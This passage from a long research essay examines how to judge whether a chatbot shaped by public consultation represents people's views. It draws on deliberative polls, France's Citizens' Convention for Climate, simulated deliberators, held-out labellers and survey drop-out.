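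Not every influence is bad. Ruth might come to like balanced replies because they taught her something about her opponents' reasons, and be glad of the change. Or she might come to like them because she has stopped hoping for anything better. Her rating would be the same in both cases, so the company should ask her what changed and whether she welcomes it. Her answer is useful but not decisive, because a chatbot that can change what she wants from a reply may also change how she feels about that change.

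People who haven't used the chatbot provide an independent check. Suppose 75% of people who have used it for six months approve of a set of replies, compared with 60% of similar people who have never used it. Both groups judged the same replies, so the difference comes from the judges. The company could test whether users have learned to recognise quality or merely become used to one style by randomly assigning people to a balanced or an opinionated version for several months, then asking everyone to judge replies from both. If each group prefers the version it used, later approval can't show which version is better. If both groups prefer the balanced one, habit can't fully explain that preference.

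This check becomes harder as the chatbot spreads. Once most of the country uses it, a new random sample will be mostly people whose standards it has already influenced. The old survey forms would then be among the few records of what people wanted before they used it.

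## Judging after deliberation

A chatbot may change what people want by accident, but some consultations do so deliberately, because the organisers want to know what people think after hearing the arguments. Suppose the company had invited Ruth and the other 499 to spend a weekend listening to experts disagree about political neutrality and discussing it in small groups. Ruth arrives wanting equal room on every question, but by the end she wants it only for disagreements about values, not facts.

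If the company follows this new rule, it again has to decide who should judge the result. Ruth and the others understand the rule, but they are no longer typical, because the rest of the country didn't attend the deliberation. Judging could go to their peers, who are still typical but haven't heard the arguments that led to the rule.

### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive balanced briefing materials and join moderated discussions. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method, and Salon's *Civil discourse over "civil war"* (2019) reports that organisers have used it more than 100 times around the world. In a 1991 book quoted by Democracy Journal, Fishkin wrote that the aim is to learn what opinions people would hold if they could examine an issue properly.

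*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the most ambitious examples, America in One Room. The organisers chose 47 policy proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They wrote arguments for and against each, and had experts with opposing views and an advisory committee check the materials. A random sample of registered American voters rated every proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before seeing the arguments.

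In September 2019, 526 of these voters travelled to Dallas for a long weekend. The organisers assigned them at random to groups of about 13. Moderators, trained not to reveal their own opinions, took each group through the competing arguments. The groups also chose questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Nobody voted in public or tried to reach a joint decision. Just before leaving, participants confidentially filled in the same questionnaire again.

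A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions at about the same times, but received no briefing and joined no discussions. This group shows what would have happened without the weekend. For example, Democrats in Dallas rated their feelings towards Republicans at 19.5 degrees on a "feeling thermometer" before the weekend and 32.6 after it, a rise of 13.1. In the control group, Democrats' ratings fell by 0.7, so the estimated effect of the weekend is the difference, 13.8 degrees.

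The control group also matters because people who first answer 0 or 10 can only move inwards, so random inconsistency alone would make them look more moderate the second time. Participants with extreme answers became more moderate on all 26 of the most divisive proposals, and in every case the change remained significant when the researchers compared it with the control group's.

### How far opinions moved

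Many of the changes in Dallas were large. These are some of the biggest.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
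| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

On the 26 most divisive proposals, the two parties' average ratings moved closer together in 22 cases. The control group barely changed.

Suppose a Democratic president had dropped the savings bonds because of this poll. Few of the Democrats who had been in Dallas would have objected, since only about a fifth of them still supported the idea. But most other Democrats probably still supported it, and they might have thought the president had ignored them. Both groups would have been reporting their real opinions.

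The company can't close this gap just by sending its peer evaluators a leaflet. Fishkin and colleagues report that in separate tests of the effect of information in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all.

### Pressure, briefings and volunteers

Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push groups towards extremes. If most members already lean one way, they'll mostly hear arguments for that side, and they may also adjust their opinions to match one another's. Fishkin and colleagues reply that their design counters both tendencies. Random assignment and balanced briefings bring in arguments from each side, and confidential questionnaires let people disagree privately.

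The results fit this reply, since the parties mostly moved closer together. But confidentiality only protects people from being seen to disagree. A Republican who has spent three days with friendly people who know undocumented immigrants may be responding to their arguments or to their company, and the questionnaire doesn't show which. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Politeness might explain that answer, but acquiescence can't, because people had to reject a statement to give it.

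Whoever writes the briefing decides which arguments people hear first. As a safeguard, Fishkin has people with opposing views vet it. The results offer some reassurance, because opinion moved in both political directions. Republicans became more sympathetic to immigrants, while Democrats turned against some expensive proposals from their own side. A company that briefed people about its own chatbot would need outsiders to vet the materials, including some who dislike the product.

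Another worry is that people who agree to give up a weekend for politics are unusual. Fishkin and colleagues address this by drawing a random sample and surveying it before the event, so that anyone can compare participants with others at the start. On the feeling thermometer, Republicans in Dallas began at 20.2 degrees towards Democrats, and those in the control group at 19.5. But two groups that start with similar opinions may not be equally open to persuasion. If people who enjoy hearing other opinions are more likely to accept the invitation, the poll will exaggerate how much the whole country would change. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* also points out that the evidence that deliberation reduces polarisation comes from in-person meetings, so the company would have to test an online version separately.

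### A year later

Informed judges may change again after the weekend ends. Fishkin and colleagues surveyed both groups again and report that some effects faded while others lasted. More than a year after Dallas, close to the 2020 election, participants' voting intentions still differed greatly from the control group's. PolicyEd (2022), an educational site, says that participants eventually returned to their old views but were more likely to take part in civic life. According to a summary by PoliSciData, the follow-up paper, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found that greater political engagement best explained the lasting differences.

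So if the company waits a year before asking Ruth for a verdict, she may judge the chatbot's replies by the opinion she held before the weekend. She might then reject the rule she helped to write, even if the chatbot followed it perfectly. If the company wants her to judge whether the replies honour the views she gave, it should show her the questionnaire she completed at the end of the weekend. To get her informed opinion on whether the rule was a good one, it should ask her soon after the discussions, or repeat the main arguments first.

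### How the French assembly made its proposals

Deliberative polls usually end with a questionnaire about the issues. In France, people who had deliberated also came back to grade how their government had handled their proposals.

President Emmanuel Macron announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests that had begun partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. The convention was asked to find fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised to submit its proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to the government.

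Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues were part of a team of 30 researchers who observed the process, which they describe in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (2022). The organisers started with 300,000 random phone numbers and chose people to match the population on characteristics such as age, education and region. They did not select for opinions about climate change, and the 159 people who took part were more concerned about the environment than the general public.

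The organisers assigned members at random to groups on housing, work, transport, food and consumption. Members questioned experts and drafted proposals over several long weekends. Between meetings, technical advisers assessed the drafts and lawyers rewrote them as legal text, which members then revised.

In June 2020, the whole assembly voted on 150 measures, arranged in 44 blocks. It rejected only a cut in the working week to 28 hours. Nearly all the other blocks won at least 85% of the vote, though a lower speed limit on motorways got only 60%. Giraudet and colleagues think that voting in blocks raised approval, because members couldn't reject one measure without rejecting the rest of its block. Each member had also worked on only about a fifth of the measures. When members later judged the government, they mostly compared its actions with proposals that they had approved but other members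 had drafted.

One episode shows the kind of pressure that a confidential questionnaire can't prevent. At the first meeting, 72 of 136 members surveyed supported raising the carbon tax. At the second, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion of the tax, and the assembly never took it up again. By the last meeting, 57% of those voting wanted to wait five years before discussing an increase. Some members may have changed their minds for good reasons, but the assembly dropped the subject before hearing all the arguments.

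### What the government did and how members marked it

Macron accepted 146 of the 149 proposals. He turned down the lower speed limit, a 4% tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. The government then altered many of the proposals he had accepted. For instance, the members wanted to make "ecocide", or severe damage to the environment, a crime, but the government proposed a lesser offence.

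In February 2021, members met by video to judge the government's response. Before they voted, advisers reported on how closely the government had followed each measure. In *Tableau du Groupe d'appui* (2021), Martin and Geoffron classed the proposal for carbon scores on products as being put into effect, although the government's bill made it part of a broader environmental label. Members, 123 of whom were registered to vote, then gave marks out of ten.

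| Question | Valid marks | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do you feel about the government's follow-up on the proposals? | 96 | 3.3 | 3 |
| How far does the follow-up make it possible to reach the 40% target fairly? | 92 | 2.5 | 2 |
| How far did the Convention help to limit climate change in France? | 84 | 6.0 | 7 |
| How far can citizens' assemblies improve democratic life? | 98 | 7.6 | 8 |

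About 20 members gave the follow-up zero, and a similar number gave zeros to many individual measures, regardless of what the advisers had reported. Giraudet and colleagues suspect that some of them were voting strategically to send a message. Removing 20 zeros would raise the average on the first question from 3.3 to about 4.2, which is still a poor mark.

The marks varied with how the government had treated each measure. Natura Sciences (2021) reports that the highest mark, 6.1, went to a change to the constitution's first article, on which Macron had proposed a referendum. The weakened ecocide measure got 2.7. The marks therefore seem to reflect more than members' general mood.

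### How others judged the same response

The government's verdict was much more favourable. According to Natura Sciences, the government counted 75 measures as implemented and the other 71 it had accepted as in progress. But Giraudet and colleagues report that, in its study of the climate bill's likely impact, the government estimated that the measures would achieve only half to two thirds of the target. The High Council on Climate, an official advisory body, thought the true figure was lower.

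Outside analysts disagreed with one another. In *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate* (June 2021), Courant classed 10% of the proposals as accepted unchanged, 37% as modified or watered down and 53% as rejected. In *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (2025), Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith found that the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations as proposed and another 51% in modified form, a greater impact than people generally assumed. The later study could include four more years of policy, and analysts can also disagree about how much a measure can change and still count as the same measure.

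These figures can be roughly compared with the members' marks by giving a measure 10 if the government adopts it as written, 5 if it adopts a modified version and 0 otherwise. Courant's figures then average about 2.9 and Averchenkova and colleagues' about 4.6, with the members' 3.3 in between. Giving half marks for any modification is arbitrary, and the conversion gives a ban on some advertising the same weight as renovating every home in France. Still, the members' marks don't look far harsher than the assessments of people who had no proposals at stake.

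### What the marks say about leniency

The members had given up weekends for months, and many said they were proud of taking part, so they had good reason to feel ownership. Yet they did not rate the response much higher than outside analysts did, as they should have if contributing simply made people generous. People who supply preferences can evidently judge harshly when someone else carries out their wishes and changes them in the process.

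But the members had judged two different things. They voted overwhelmingly for their own proposals, then gave the government low marks for altering them. Pride in the proposals could explain both results, because the more someone likes a plan, the more any change to it looks like damage. Ruth might similarly overrate a summary of her group's rule and underrate the chatbot the company trained on it.

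The promise to act "without filter" also set a standard that almost any government would have missed. Members may have been angrier than if nobody had asked for their views, like the people in Folger's experiments who spoke and still got a poor result. A company that told its 500 participants only that it would consider their views might be judged less harshly for the same chatbot.

The members also gave their marks when Parliament was about to debate the climate bill. Modern Ghana quotes one member, Benoit Baubry, calling on parliamentarians to strengthen the bill with amendments, and a low mark was a way of putting pressure on them. The people who returned may also have been the most committed, or the most disappointed, of the original 159. Most importantly, nobody put the same questions to a random sample of French people who had read the same assessments. Without that comparison, we can't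 tell whether the low marks reflect the members' role or a weak response from the government.

### What the wider public thought

Giraudet and colleagues report what the public thought of the proposals themselves, using surveys of two samples of about 1,000 people, one taken before the Convention published its proposals and the other a few months after. More than 65% supported each measure that the survey presented as a candidate for a referendum, with little difference between the two samples.

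Trust in the assembly doesn't explain this support. In the second survey, only 42% had heard of the assembly, and 74% of those doubted that its members were representative. Just 28% of the whole sample were confident that randomly chosen citizens could deliberate productively on complex issues. The public liked the proposals but hadn't helped to write them and had little faith in the people who did, so the support can't have come from ownership or a sense of having had a say.

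The gap between the public's 65% and the 85% or more that most blocks won inside the assembly can't be attributed to ownership alone. The assembly voted on bundles of measures after months of study, while survey respondents judged a selection of measures one at a time. Members also held greener views than the public to begin with.

A referendum would have been a stricter test, and the members had the right to ask for one. They voted against holding one on their practical measures, by majorities of 60% to 80%. Some argued that the public would not be as "enlightened" as the members had become, or that people would really be voting for or against Macron. Others dreaded having to campaign. The assembly did ask for referendums on the constitution and on ecocide, but none took place. So the members, who had deliberated, stopped the public, who hadn't, from judging most of their work, although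 the survey suggests that the public might have approved.

Ireland let the whole electorate judge in three referendums that followed its citizens' assemblies, and voters agreed with the assembly in two. That is encouraging, but three referendums are too few to show how often the public will accept what deliberators recommend. Voters had also been through a campaign, so they were better informed than people who answer a survey without warning.

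### Simulating an informed judge

The ideal judge of Ruth's new rule might be a fresh random sample of people who had spent their own weekend deliberating. Convening one is expensive (the French Convention cost €6.7 million), so the company might prefer to simulate it. It could give AI agents the characteristics of real people, have them discuss the arguments and then ask for their verdict.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea against a real deliberative poll. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether the country should finish building two nuclear reactors. Among members who took a side, the share in favour of finishing them was 57.0% at first, 59.3% after studying the briefing materials, and 59.2% after a three-day meeting.

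These percentages stayed steady even though the undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. Support for finishing the reactors rose from about 37% of the whole panel to 57%, while opposition rose from about 28% to 39%. People who had been unsure split in roughly the same way as those who already had an opinion.

The researchers built 498 agents, giving each the age, sex, province, occupation and party recorded for a real respondent. The agents read short summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six for three rounds. The researchers repeated the experiment with six language models.

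Before reading anything, between 29% and 89% of the agents who took a side favoured finishing the reactors, depending on the model. After the debates, between 31% and 49% did. With all six models, the majority ended up favouring stopping construction, the opposite of the real panel's conclusion. Every model gave the real outcome when asked directly, so a lack of that information does not explain the mismatch.

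To test whether the agents were persuading one another, Jang and colleagues reran the discussions with each agent seeing only its own earlier remarks. The final shares differed from those in the real debates by at most nine points, so much of the movement evidently came from the models themselves rather than from the exchange of arguments. In a separate test, agents read an argument against their current position. When it was labelled as another participant's, 10% to 57% switched sides, depending on the model, compared with 81% to 93% when it was labelled as the agent's own.

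Telling agents what their real counterparts had first answered brought the final results closer to the panel's, at 43% to 54%, but mostly because agents took the side they were told to take. A simulated Ruth who repeats her survey answer can't show what she would think after hearing the arguments.

The test put the agents at some disadvantages. Each knew only five facts about a person, whereas Park and colleagues' far more accurate agents drew on a two-hour interview. The simulated debate also offered much less than a three-day meeting with experts and moderators, and the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off. Agents built from more detail might do better. But Park and colleagues tested whether agents could reproduce people's existing answers, and an agent that does this well could still change its answers for different reasons from the person it imitates. Before relying on simulated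 deliberators, the company would have to show that their answers change as real participants' do, which requires at least one real deliberative poll on a similar question.

Jang and colleagues see more promise in using the agents to collect arguments, because the agents produced varied reasons for both sides. The company could show those reasons to human judges who hadn't attended the weekend. It should first compare them with what people said in the real discussions, because the researchers had no way to check whether the agents' arguments reflected concerns real people would raise.

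## Whether approval extends beyond the people consulted

A fresh sample of the public is useful even when nobody has deliberated for a weekend. The company adjusted the chatbot to suit Ruth and the other 499, so they could all like it while the rest of the country finds it irritating.

Statisticians face the same problem when they build models. A model with many adjustable settings can closely match the data it learned from, partly by matching accidents that won't recur, so statisticians test it on data it hasn't seen. By the same logic, the company should test its chatbot on people whose answers it didn't use.

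### How fitting inflates approval

Suppose the company is choosing among 100 possible rules, and exactly half the country supports each one. In a random sample of 500 people, support for any one rule will usually fall within about four points of 50%. But the company adopts the rule with the most support in the sample, and that rule will reach about 56% if support for each rule is unrelated to support for the others. If the same 500 people then judge the rule, about 56% will approve of it, compared with about 50% of a new sample. If the company had consulted only 20 people, the top rule would have reached about 77%.

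Luck added very little to the support for Ruth's rule. About two thirds of the 500 wanted roughly what she wanted, so almost any other sample of that size would have picked the same winner. Luck matters more when a company uses people's answers to settle many close questions. The participants who wrote rules for Huang and colleagues cast 38,252 votes, or about 139 for each of the 275 statements left after moderation. With so few votes per statement, some rules probably made the cut-off by luck, and a new sample of people would like those rules slightly less.

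The generalisation gap is mean approval among preference-givers minus mean approval among peer evaluators. If 72% of the 500 preference-givers approve of the chatbot and 62% of a new random sample do, the gap is 10 percentage points.

Fitting is only one possible cause of those 10 points. Ownership, acquiescence, recognition, changed preferences and a difference in how the company recruited the two groups can all widen or narrow the gap.

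The effect of luck shrinks predictably as the company consults more people. In the example with 100 rules, consulting 2,000 people instead of 500 would cut the excess approval due to luck from about six points to three. There is no reason to expect the effect of pride to fall at that rate.

### Models that learned their annotators' habits

AI researchers first encountered this problem in a simpler form, on questions with right answers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets written by paid workers. For OpenBookQA, workers wrote multiple-choice questions based on scientific facts. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions that required everyday knowledge. For MNLI, they read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

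A small number of people had written most of each collection. If one of them tends to make the right answer longer than the wrong ones, a model can learn to pick long answers and score well without understanding the questions. The researchers first tested whether BERT, a strong language model at the time, did better when given the identity of each item's writer.

| Collection | Writers | Items | Accuracy without the writer's identity | Accuracy with it |
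|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 5,457 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 11,096 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 380 | 402,517 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The model was more accurate on all three datasets when it was given the writer's identity, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. It could also often identify an item's writer from the text alone. It did this well for the most productive writers in CommonsenseQA and for the one who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, but poorly for the most productive writers in MNLI.

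The researchers then trained the model on some writers' items and tested it on other writers' items. They compared the results with those from an ordinary random split, in which the same writers contribute to both training and testing. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was between 12 and 23 points lower for each of five groups of new writers. On the other two collections, accuracy fell in about half the cases and rose in the rest.

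New writers might have written harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved between 10% and 30% of a writer's items into the training data and removed the same number written by other people. If the writer's items were hard in themselves, this swap should have made little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for all the most productive writers, so the model had not previously learned their habits. On MNLI, which has 380 writers and far more items, accuracy hardly changed.

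They recommend that different people write the test data and the training data. Their annotators wrote questions, so the study measured a model's accuracy, not anyone's approval. But it shows how much a random split can hide when a few people supply most of the data.

### Labellers whose rankings trained nothing

Ouyang and colleagues applied a similar test to human preferences when they trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The "held-out" labellers, who produced no training data, came from the same firms as the contractors who did. Both groups greatly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from.

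The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups. They trained a reward model on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by the contractors whose preferences they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by the contractors left out.

Differences in experience can't easily explain this 2.8-point gap, because everyone had done the same job under the same instructions. Pride can't easily explain it either, because the researchers compared predictions with choices and nobody rated their own contribution. The gap is therefore a cleaner measure of fitting than a comparison of approval rates would be.

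It was so small for several reasons. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is reading, so it can't store one contractor's tastes separately from another's. The contractors had also passed a screening test and received detailed instructions, which probably made their choices more alike. They agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The held-out labellers, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed with one another more often, at 77.3%.

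But these held-out labellers were new contractors, and the customers who would use the model could have wanted something else. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers hadn't written the prompts and might have misread what the customers meant. If a company hires its labellers and judges from the same agencies, it learns whether approval extends to other people those agencies would hire.

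### More people or more answers from each

A company that wants its results to hold for everyone has to choose between spending its budget on many judgements from a few people and a few judgements from each of many people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows how this choice affects a reward model.

They distinguish two kinds of generalisation. A model may predict new choices by the people it learned from, or choices by people who are not in its training data. Their mathematical result concerns the second kind and bounds how far a model's average error on its training data can differ from its average error in the whole population.

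Suppose m people, drawn at random from the population, each judge n examples. Let W be the typical variance in the model's error across examples for the same person, and B the variance in its average error across people. When m is large, the limit is roughly √(2 ln(2/δ) × (W/n + B)/m), where δ is the chance that the limit fails.

More examples from each person reduce W/n but not B, so some uncertainty remains even with unlimited examples per person, and only more people can reduce it. For a fixed total number of examples, the limit is lowest when each example comes from a different, randomly chosen person.

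The same arithmetic applies when the company measures approval. Suppose people approve of 60% of the chatbot's replies on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between people. If ten people judge 100 replies each, the estimate has a margin of error of about 13 points. However many more replies those ten people judge, the margin stays above about 12 points. If 1,000 people judge one reply each, it falls to 3 points.

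When everyone wants the same thing, B is small and a few dozen labellers may be enough. This may be why InstructGPT's gap was modest. People differ much more on a question such as rent caps, so thousands of judgements from 40 contractors would be weak evidence of what the country wants.

A single model can't please everybody on such questions, even if it generalises perfectly. Barreto and colleagues give the example of two answers, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. Always choosing the more popular answer disappoints 49% of users every time. They therefore propose reward models that adapt to each user after a few examples. The company would then need to test with new people whether the shared part of the model suits them and how well the model adapts to them.

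### Five statements about abortion

The experiments on labellers concern choices between answers. Fish and colleagues tested something closer to Ruth's case, a written summary of people's opinions, on a fresh sample. Their system used 100 Americans' long descriptions of their views on abortion to write five statements, each meant to represent a fifth of the population. The 100 people in the new sample rated how well each statement captured their own views, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

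Some of the five statements contradict others, so nobody should expect to agree with all of them. The researchers therefore matched each person to one statement, choosing the matching that produced the highest average rating while assigning exactly 20 people to each statement. People rated their matched statements 5.31 on average. Fifty-four said the statement captured their view "exceptionally" and another 30 said "excellently". Only one person gave a rating below "well", the midpoint of the scale.

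The new sample's opinions played no part in writing the statements, so the system couldn't have fitted them to these judges. But the matching used the judges' own ratings to pick the statement each person liked most, as far as the limit of 20 allowed. Across all the statements they saw, people's average rating was only 2.74. The score of 5.31 therefore shows that most people could find a statement that suited them among the five, but not that they would have approved of a single statement chosen for all of them. A chatbot with one rule for everybody has to satisfy people without any matching.

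The system also had a strong competitor in GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first sample's written answers and simply asked for five representative statements, which the same 100 judges rated. With the same kind of matching, these statements averaged 5.15. Seventy-eight judges gave ratings in the top two levels, and three gave ratings below "well".

Fish and colleagues used a standard of fair representation to check whether a set of statements had left people out. If 20 of the 100 people would all rate some other statement at a certain level or higher, at least one of them should rate their matched statement at least that highly. The researchers looked for the largest group, of any size, for which this was not true, using the other system's statements as alternatives. That group had five people for their own system's statements and nine for GPT-4o's.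 Both were well below 20, though a statement that neither system had produced might have attracted a larger group.

Both sets drew on the first sample's opinions, so the small difference between them can't show how much the consultation helped. The main positions on abortion are well known, so perhaps GPT-4o could have written five equally popular statements without reading anybody's answers. A new sample's approval therefore doesn't prove that the first sample's opinions were necessary.

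### When a sample can speak for everyone

Fish and colleagues also proved a theorem about when statements written for a sample will represent the whole population. The danger is that a system might find statements that please the people in the sample and hardly anyone else.

Whether this can happen depends on how complicated people's preferences are. The researchers measure this by the VC dimension, a concept from machine learning theory. It is the size of the largest group of people in which, for every possible subset, there is a statement that the subset's members rate above some level and the rest of the group rate below it. If opinions varied along just three scales, such as religious to secular, and people preferred statements close to their own position, the VC dimension would be 4. If every possible group had a statement tailored to it, the VC dimension would be unlimited.

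The theorem shows that when the VC dimension is finite, a system can write each statement from a random sample of the population and still, with high probability, represent the whole population fairly. The required sample size doesn't depend on population size, so a country of 300 million needs no larger a sample than one of 3 million. But the required sample size rises with the fourth power of the number of statements, so going from five statements to ten would require a sample at least 16 times as large.

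This result assumes that the system can perfectly predict how everyone would rate a statement, and the formula leaves out a constant, so the result doesn't show that 100 people are enough for five statements. It does suggest that a company takes a greater risk when it tries to represent many separate opinions than when it looks for one rule that most people accept.

### Summaries judged by 4,500 new people

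A much larger project used separate groups to write opinions and to judge summaries of them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. For each question, 300 Americans wrote opinions, 3,000 in total. Five language models then summarised between 10 and 300 opinions at a time, producing 750 summaries.

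The researchers recruited 4,500 other people as judges, six for each summary. Each judge first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy. The judges also compared it with a second summary.

Writing an opinion first gave the judges something to compare the summary with. It also made them more like the people whose opinions the models had summarised, because both groups had thought about the question. The summary couldn't include anything the judges had written, so if a judge found their view in it, one of the people summarised must have held the same view, or the summary must have been vague enough to fit different views.

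The researchers next asked AI models to predict the ratings from each judge's opinion and the summaries. The correlation between the models' ratings and the judges' did not exceed 0.4 on any of the four qualities. DeliberationJudge, a small model the researchers trained on the judges' ratings, did better, with an overall correlation of about 0.48. Each person rated a summary only once, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from people's inconsistency.

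The 0.48 also comes from a fairly easy test of generalisation. The researchers trained on a random 80% of the ratings and tested on the rest. Since each summary had six judges, nearly every summary in the test had already appeared in the training data with somebody else's rating. DeliberationJudge had to predict new people's ratings, but for summaries and questions it had been trained on.

The researchers then used DeliberationJudge to compare 18 language models. This changed whose approval they were measuring, because DeliberationJudge scored each summary against the opinions it was based on. It had been trained on the new judges' ratings, but now stood in for the original opinion-givers, who never saw a summary. Its scores estimate how well a summary suits those people and can't show whether it would suit anybody else.

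Average scores can also hide who is dissatisfied. On a question about tariffs, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions and asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeliberationJudge's scores for how well the summaries represented people were up to 0.08 lower for those who said yes. When the researchers split the opinions at random, the two groups' scores differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. If people with minority opinions are underrepresented among those a company consults, even the preference-givers' average will be too high.

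Neither this study nor the one on abortion had the people who gave the original opinions rate the same outputs as the new judges. The Habermas Machine study used both participants and outsiders, but the two groups answered different questions. So none of these studies measured the generalisation gap for a written summary.

### Who judged when AI developers asked the public

Several projects that asked the public how AI models should behave have used very different judges. Huang and colleagues hired raters through a company called Surge AI. The raters talked to two models at once and chose the better response at each turn, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The researchers found the model trained on the public's rules about as helpful as the one trained on Anthropic's. The model trained on Anthropic's rules had a small advantage on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of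 comparisons.

Another of their tests shows how a comparison with the wider population can mislead. It measured how closely each model's answers to political survey questions matched those of Americans. The model trained on the public's rules matched every political group slightly less well, by two or three points on the scale. Huang and colleagues think it scored lower because it declined to give an opinion more often, as the public's rules about impartiality implied it should.

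*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch et al., 2023) came closer to testing whether the wider public would accept the result. The researchers developed three policies for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and vaccines. For each policy, a first group of 250 to 300 Americans discussed the subject online, and GPT-4 turned their points of agreement into draft rules. Experts revised the draft, and a second group of similar size commented on it. The researchers then recruited 1,000 people to judge the finished policy. Support was 75% for the medical policy, 81% for the one on wars and 78% for the one on vaccines.

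The final judges were new, but they weren't typical of the country. They were much more enthusiastic about AI than Americans in a Pew Research Center survey, and enthusiasts were more likely to support the policies. These are the figures for medical advice.

| Opinion of AI | Americans in Pew's survey | People who judged the policy | Support for the policy among these judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 10% | 31% | 87% |
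| Equally excited and concerned | 36% | 43% | 78% |
| More concerned than excited | 52% | 26% | 54% |

If the judges had held the same mix of opinions about AI as Pew's respondents, and nothing else had differed, support would have been about 66% instead of 75%. Konya and colleagues themselves say support may have been overestimated by up to 10%.

The generalisation gap would not have revealed this problem, because peers are useful for measuring acceptability only if they resemble the population. The earlier groups came from the same online platform, Prolific, and probably shared the judges' enthusiasm. They might have given the policy about 75% too. In that case the gap would have been about zero, even though both groups overstated the country's support by nine points.

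The final judges also read background material and arguments on both sides before they voted, and support rose after they went through the policy clause by clause. The 75% to 81% therefore applies to people who had studied the policy, while most people affected by a chatbot's rules will never read them.

In OpenAI's project, no member of the public judged the proposed changes to the Model Spec. One of its two methods had an AI model look for disagreements between the participants' rankings and the company's automatic ranker, and propose changes to the rules. The method kept the changes that brought the ranker closer to the participants. Because the same rankings were used to suggest and select the changes, some could have been kept because they fit those rankings by chance. OpenAI doesn't describe checking the changes against participants whose rankings had been held out. Its staff then reviewed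 the proposals, weighing them against safety policy and practical limits, and decided which to adopt.

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, drew up a set of principles from two existing collections, one of annotators' reasons for preferring one chatbot answer to another and one of people's general statements about how AI should behave. New participants compared these principles with a set that an AI model had inferred from the annotators' choices alone. They preferred the first set both for themselves and for widespread use.

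Asking both questions is sensible, because someone may like a rule personally and still doubt that it should apply to everyone. But the participants judged lists of principles, and approving of a rule doesn't guarantee approving of a chatbot that follows it. When Bell and colleagues trained models on the two lists, the models scored about the same on standard tests, though their answers differed in emphasis.

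A company can also train a model on the original people's preferences but test its output against a different group's wishes. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes models trained on ratings from PRISM, an existing collection of people's reactions to chatbot answers. The researchers adjusted some of the models to reflect a panel that resembled American adults. GPT-5.2 then ranked all the models' answers by how well they followed the 75 rules from Huang and colleagues' public consultation. The adjusted models ranked above the one trained on everybody's ratings.

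Because other people had written the rules, a model couldn't do well just by copying the PRISM raters' peculiarities. This made the test a useful check on fitting, and it took little extra work because the rules already existed. But the judge was an AI model, and the rules recorded what one sample of Americans had wanted a few years earlier, so finding out whether people approve of the answers now would require asking them.

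### When dissatisfied people don't come back

Even a company that asks the people who supplied preferences to judge its outputs may not hear from all of them. Ruth might ignore the invitation because she dislikes what the company did with her answer. Selective return occurs when people's willingness to judge depends on what their verdict would be.

Suppose that 300 of the 500 like the chatbot, so true approval is 60%. If 80% of those who like it return, but only 50% of those who don't, the company hears from 240 satisfied people and 100 dissatisfied ones. Measured approval is then 240 out of 340, or 71%, although neither the chatbot nor anyone's opinion of it has changed.

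The error can grow if the company repeats the survey. Suppose everyone answers the first time, and each year 5% of the remaining satisfied people and 20% of the remaining dissatisfied people drop out. Approval will appear to improve steadily, from 60% to 64%, then 68%, and then 72% after three years.

The company can work out how wrong its figure could be. In the first example, 160 people didn't return. If all of them disliked the chatbot, true approval would be 48%, and if all of them liked it, 80%. That range is too wide to be much use, but it narrows a lot when nearly everyone takes part. In Konya and colleagues' project, about 90% of the people recruited for each discussion finished it. Even if everyone who left had opposed the medical policy, support would only have fallen from 75% to about 68%.

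Drop-out can also make approval look too low. Angry people may return to complain, while satisfied people see no reason to spend another half hour on the subject. Researchers can't tell from the return rate which group is missing.

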